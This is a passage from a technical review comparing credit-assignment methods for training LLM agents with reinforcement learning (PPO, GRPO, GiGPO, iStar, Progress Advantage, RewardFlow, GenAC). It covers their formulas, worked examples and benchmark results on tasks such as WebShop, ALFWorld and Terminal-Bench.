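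$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the similarity between the average update and the true gradient. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of one attempt's contribution divided by the squared length of the average update. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the result above $c$.

A good critic lowers $\nu$, and it can also lower $c$ when GAE's $\lambda$ is below 1. For example, with $\lambda=0.5$, the crude critic that values every page in the shoe shop at 0.45 shrinks the average advantage of the first click to a quarter of its true size but leaves that of the last step at full size. The average update therefore gives too much weight to the last steps, however many attempts the batch contains.

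Let the subscripts P and G stand for PPO and GRPO. If PPO has the lower $c$ and the lower $\nu$, GRPO's updates become the better aligned above a batch size of

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_G\,c_P^2-\nu_P\,c_G^2}{c_G^2-c_P^2}$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.80 and $\nu$ is 100 for PPO, and that $c$ is 0.95 and $\nu$ is 400 for GRPO. The crossover is then (400 × 0.64 − 100 × 0.9025) / (0.9025 − 0.64), or about 630 attempts:

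| Attempts per update | PPO's expected similarity | GRPO's expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2,048 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

If both noise scales were ten times as large, the crossover would move to about 6,300 attempts. Relying less on the critic also delays it. For example, if a $\lambda$ closer to 1 gave PPO a $c$ of 0.90 and a $\nu$ of 150, GRPO would need about 2,040 attempts to match PPO.

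In two simulated control tasks, the formula predicted the measured similarity with median errors of 0.003 and 0.015. In the harder task, a running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. The paper tests this explanation only in control tasks. It also fits the training results for language models, but nobody has yet shown that it is the cause.

### Results on terminal tasks

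The multi-turn test used Qwen3.5-4B, which ran shell commands for up to 64 turns per task. Both PPO versions set $\lambda$ by the length of the attempt, as in S3AC, and a larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic. The table gives the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, a similar benchmark, after 200 updates:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
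|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, for an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. Those 91 hours leave out the critic's warm-up, which the PPO runs shared. A builder who trains only one agent has to pay for all of it:

| | PPO, 128 per update | GRPO, 512 per update |
|---|---|---|
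| Attempts in the main run | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| GPU-hours in the main run | 91 | 342 |
| Attempts including the warm-up | 41,600 | 102,400 |
| GPU-hours including the warm-up | About 141 | 342 |

PPO still needs well under half as much of either. At 2,048 attempts per update, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute.

The estimates exclude fees for outside tools and processor time for the sandboxes that ran the commands, so they understate the benefit of a critic when attempts are slow or expensive. Generating attempts already took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time.

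The maths results followed the same pattern at different batch sizes. The best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update. With 1,024 or more attempts, GRPO tied with the two PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily. A builder who keeps a critic with large batches is therefore better off setting $\lambda$ close to 1.

The terminal comparison has one training run per method and batch size, and its error bars of 0.5 to 0.9 points reflect only variation between repeated evaluations. Its critics also had access to the grading tests and the target state. Removing the answers from the critic's input made little difference in maths, but the paper does not repeat this comparison for terminal agents. Every critic used the same backbone as its agent, so the results do not show whether a smaller critic, or a head on the agent's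 own network, would keep PPO ahead for longer.

In an earlier comparison, VETTA trained on about 128 attempts per update, a size at which a critic had a clear advantage in these results. An improvement over GRPO at that size may not hold with a batch sixteen times as large.

### GiGPO: attempts that pass through the same situation

GiGPO, the method of Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, adds a comparison of single steps to GRPO:

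1. The agent makes several attempts at a task from the same starting state.
2. The software finds identical environment states across these attempts and groups the actions that the agent took from each one.
3. Each action gets the discounted reward that followed it in its own attempt.
4. Subtracting the group's average gives the step's advantage, which GiGPO combines with the usual GRPO advantage.

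Suppose 20 attempts start from the shoe shop's results page. Eight click A and six of those succeed, while twelve click B and three of those succeed. GRPO's baseline is 9/20 = 0.45 at every step. GiGPO adds a baseline of 6/8 = 0.75 on A's page, so a choice there that leads to success gets +0.25 in the step comparison instead of +0.55. This average estimates $V$ for A's page without a network, but its standard error is about 0.15 because it comes from only eight attempts.

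Discounting lets the method rank a detour below a direct route. Suppose one attempt clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it, while a second attempt clicks "next page" on the same results page and fails. With $\gamma=0.95$, the wrong click, the right click and "next page" have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0, and advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The order is right, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the attempt later succeeded.

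Feng, Xue and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and 9% on WebShop, with almost no extra time and no extra model. GiGPO works only if different attempts often reach the same states, and estimates of how often that happens vary widely. *GAGPO* (2026) found that 5 to 7% of GiGPO's steps in ALFWorld had no other step from the same state to be compared with, while *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports 30 to 36%.

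Many matches come from agents that loop, so these matches may become rarer as the agent improves. In the *GAGPO* measurements, the average group shrank from 48 steps to 29 between training steps 60 and 120, although the share of unmatched steps did not rise.

A match can also be misleading. The results page looks the same on turn 2 and turn 14, but with a limit of 15 turns, its value on turn 14 is close to zero. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids such false matches by requiring matched steps to have the same history. However, 34% of WebShop steps and 45% of ALFWorld steps then get no signal from the comparison, because they have no partner or all their partners had the same outcome.

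Irrelevant text is a smaller problem. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inserted distracting sentences into ALFWorld's observations and grouped observations that were at least 95% similar. The agent reached a 95.3% success rate, compared with 95.0% for exact matching on clean text.

Steps in search tasks are harder to group because each query returns different passages. *KnowGPO* (2026) grouped steps by the similarity of their retrieved text, but 48% of steps still matched no other step. Conversations and large software projects probably have even fewer repeated states.

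### iStar: rewards from a ratio of probabilities

iStar does not need repeated states. Its creators, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model alongside the agent. At each training step they pair successful attempts with failed ones and use DPO to make the second model favour the successes. The reward for a step compares that model, $\pi_\phi$, with the agent's previous version:

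$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

iStar normalises these rewards across all the attempts at a task, then adds them to the attempt's outcome advantage. Zhai and colleagues' scorer uses a similar ratio, but it learns from pairs of actions taken in the same situation. iStar compares whole attempts, so it never has to return to an earlier state.

Whole attempts can teach a model the value of one click, as in the shoe shop example. In the 100 attempts from the start of this report, 30 successes and 10 failures went through A, while 15 successes and 45 failures went through B. If we pair each success with each failure that made the other click, 30 × 45 = 1,350 pairs favour A and 15 × 10 = 150 favour B, so 90% of these pairs push the model towards A, the better click.

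The method assumes that credit for a whole attempt ends up on the right steps. Liu and colleagues prove that their training objective amounts to learning step rewards whose sum predicts which attempt wins. The data constrains only those sums, so the model needs attempts that share some steps and differ in others to assign credit to individual steps. It learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, and it would learn slowly from long attempts decided mostly by luck.

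In the results below, RLOO is a relative of GRPO that uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline. The agents have 7 billion parameters, and the spread is over three training seeds:

| Success rate | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2% ± 4.5 | Not tested |
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
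| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the spread, but the gain on VisualSokoban, an image-based version of the puzzle, is clearer. In a single-seed ablation on WebShop, success was 89.1% with a reward for each step and 82.0% with a reward for each token.

iStar also works where a judge, instead of a program, scores the outcome. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, it raised a Llama agent's score on hard cases from 6.68 to 7.16 when the agent talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues call this a 48% increase, but it is 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or 7%.

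iStar saves little memory over a learned critic. It replaces the critic's value head, but it still needs a backbone for its second model, which is separate from the agent and trains throughout.

### Progress Advantage: a score from an agent that has already trained

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues showed that a similar ratio is available without training a second model. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each situation, the ideal policy then maximises

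$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms leaves the advantage on one side:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

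With $\beta=0.25$, reference probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and Q-values of 0.75 and 0.25, the ideal policy on the results page clicks A with probability 0.83. The scores are +0.18 for A and −0.32 for B, which differ by 0.50, the same as the Q-values. Both are lower than the earlier advantages of +0.30 and −0.20 because $V$ is now the value of the improved policy and includes the penalty.

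Earlier work treated the same ratio as the reward, which is valid only in a deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, recovering the reward also requires the values of successive states, which the two models' probabilities don't include. The advantage doesn't need this correction because $Q$ already averages over what might happen next.

The derivation assumes that training reached the ideal policy and that the builder has the true reference model. Oh and colleagues mostly had to use public pairs, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, which differ by more than one round of reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of using the wrong reference, they trained a 3-billion-parameter agent themselves and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts. With the true reference, this method picked a successful attempt on all 64 Sokoban puzzles. With the public base model, it beat random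 selection by only 4.1 points.

The next table shows how well the score chose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. In the "single attempt" column, the agent always took its most probable token:

| Success rate | Random pick of 8 | Single attempt | Chosen by Progress Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| τ²-Bench, airline tasks | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
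| AgentDojo | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% |

On the last two benchmarks, using a scorer to choose among eight attempts did no better than making one careful attempt. The method also needs a rule for combining token scores into one number, such as the mean or the minimum. Oh and colleagues chose the best rule for each task, which inflates their results, although a single fixed rule still beat the other scorers.

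Most of these tests evaluate whole attempts, and none ranks several actions from the same situation. The ratio also reflects whatever reinforcement learning rewarded. If training taught an agent to click on advertisements, those clicks would score highly. The ratio can therefore screen attempts by a well-trained agent with little compute, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that training introduced.

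### RewardFlow: values spread over a graph

GiGPO gives a good early step a low score if the same attempt fails later. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by joining all the attempts at a task into a graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each valid action is an arrow to the next state. A node $d$ steps from the nearest observed success has value $\gamma^d$, and a node with no route to success has value 0. The reward for an action is the change in value, which RewardFlow then compares with the rewards of other actions from the same node.

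Suppose the agent clicks A in two attempts. In one it chooses the right colour and buys the shoes, and in the other it buys the wrong colour. With $\gamma=0.9$, the results page has a value of 0.73 and A's page has a value of 0.81, so the click on A earns +0.08 in both attempts. The right colour leads to a page with a value of 0.90 and earns +0.09. If the wrong colour leads to a page with no observed route to success, that choice earns −0.81, so the failed attempt is penalised for the colour choice and not for the click on A.

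The graph records whether success is possible from a page and how far away success is, but not how often the agent succeeds. QLASS's best-child targets have the same weakness, which is worse in random environments. If three attempts go through B, there is a 58% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case B's page gets the same value as A's. Only the outcome part of the advantage can then distinguish the two clicks.

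| Success rate | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B agent | 49.5% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7B agent | 70.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| WebShop, 7B agent | 65.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Sokoban, 7B agent | 26.0% | 37.8% | 67.4% |

Sokoban suits RewardFlow well because the game's states are exact and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Part of the gain elsewhere comes from cleaner data. In a separate ALFWorld test with a 3B agent, RewardFlow led GiGPO by 7.6 points, but the lead fell to 4.2 when GiGPO used the same state matching and invalid-action filter. The comparisons include general-purpose process reward models but no critic trained on the agent's own attempts.

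Building the graph takes about two seconds per training step. Like GiGPO, RewardFlow depends on recognising shared states, and it gives no signal on a task where every attempt fails. On search tasks, it merged passages with similar meanings and beat GiGPO by about two points. Accuracy barely changed when the similarity threshold rose from 0.80 to 1.00, so loose matching may not explain that gain.

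### GenAC: a critic that reasons first

GenAC keeps the critic but has it reason in words before it estimates a value. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that some value functions need more sequential steps than a value head can perform in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and that writing out the reasoning provides those steps. Their critic reads the problem and the partial solution, then ends its reasoning with a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. The prompt also gives the agent's size and recent average reward, since the same partial solution has a different value for a weaker agent.

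The critic first trains on examples of reasoning from GPT-5, then learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for predicting $\hat v$ when the outcome is $r$. The second stage matters more. On a test of value prediction, the trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 itself.

| Test on mathematics | Value head | GenAC |
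|---|---|---|
| Squared error, familiar problems | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Best of 2 candidate steps identified | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Best of 8 candidate steps identified | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Average accuracy of the trained agent | 50.4% | 51.9% |

Value heads had similar errors on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whereas GenAC's errors fell steadily with model size. The agent improved much less than the predictions did. Nearly all of its 1.5-point gain comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, although Shan and colleagues report that GenAC also stayed ahead in repeated runs.

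Each training iteration needs about 2.1 times the computation of PPO, measured on single-turn maths, the only setting in which they trained agents. An agent's critic would have to reason again at every turn, over a growing history. The extra reasoning should help when the critic's input contains the evidence but takes work to interpret, as with a long error log. It cannot help when success depends on information the critic can't see, such as which drawer holds the watch. A two-block critic was also already good enough for ALFWorld. The whole-number scale is coarse, too. Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld critic typically scored two actions 0.008 apart, a difference that a scale with steps of 0.1 would usually round away.

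### Which methods can replace a Q head

Not all of these scores are available before the agent acts. The first two methods below can only grade steps that the agent has already taken:

| Method | Extra model | Can it score an action before the agent takes it? |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | None | No |
| RewardFlow | None, except a text encoder for search tasks | No |
| iStar | A second model, trained throughout | In principle, but the published tests use it only for training |
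| Progress Advantage | The reference model, with no training | Yes, but most published tests compare finished attempts |
| GenAC | A critic that writes out its reasoning | In maths, yes; untested for agents |

For training alone, a builder can choose a method by counting repeated states in a few hundred logged attempts. If most steps share a state with another step that had a different outcome, GiGPO is the natural baseline, and a critic must beat it at the planned batch size to justify the memory it uses. If few steps do, as in search, the practical options are a critic or iStar at small batch sizes, and plain GRPO when it is feasible to collect thousands of attempts per update.
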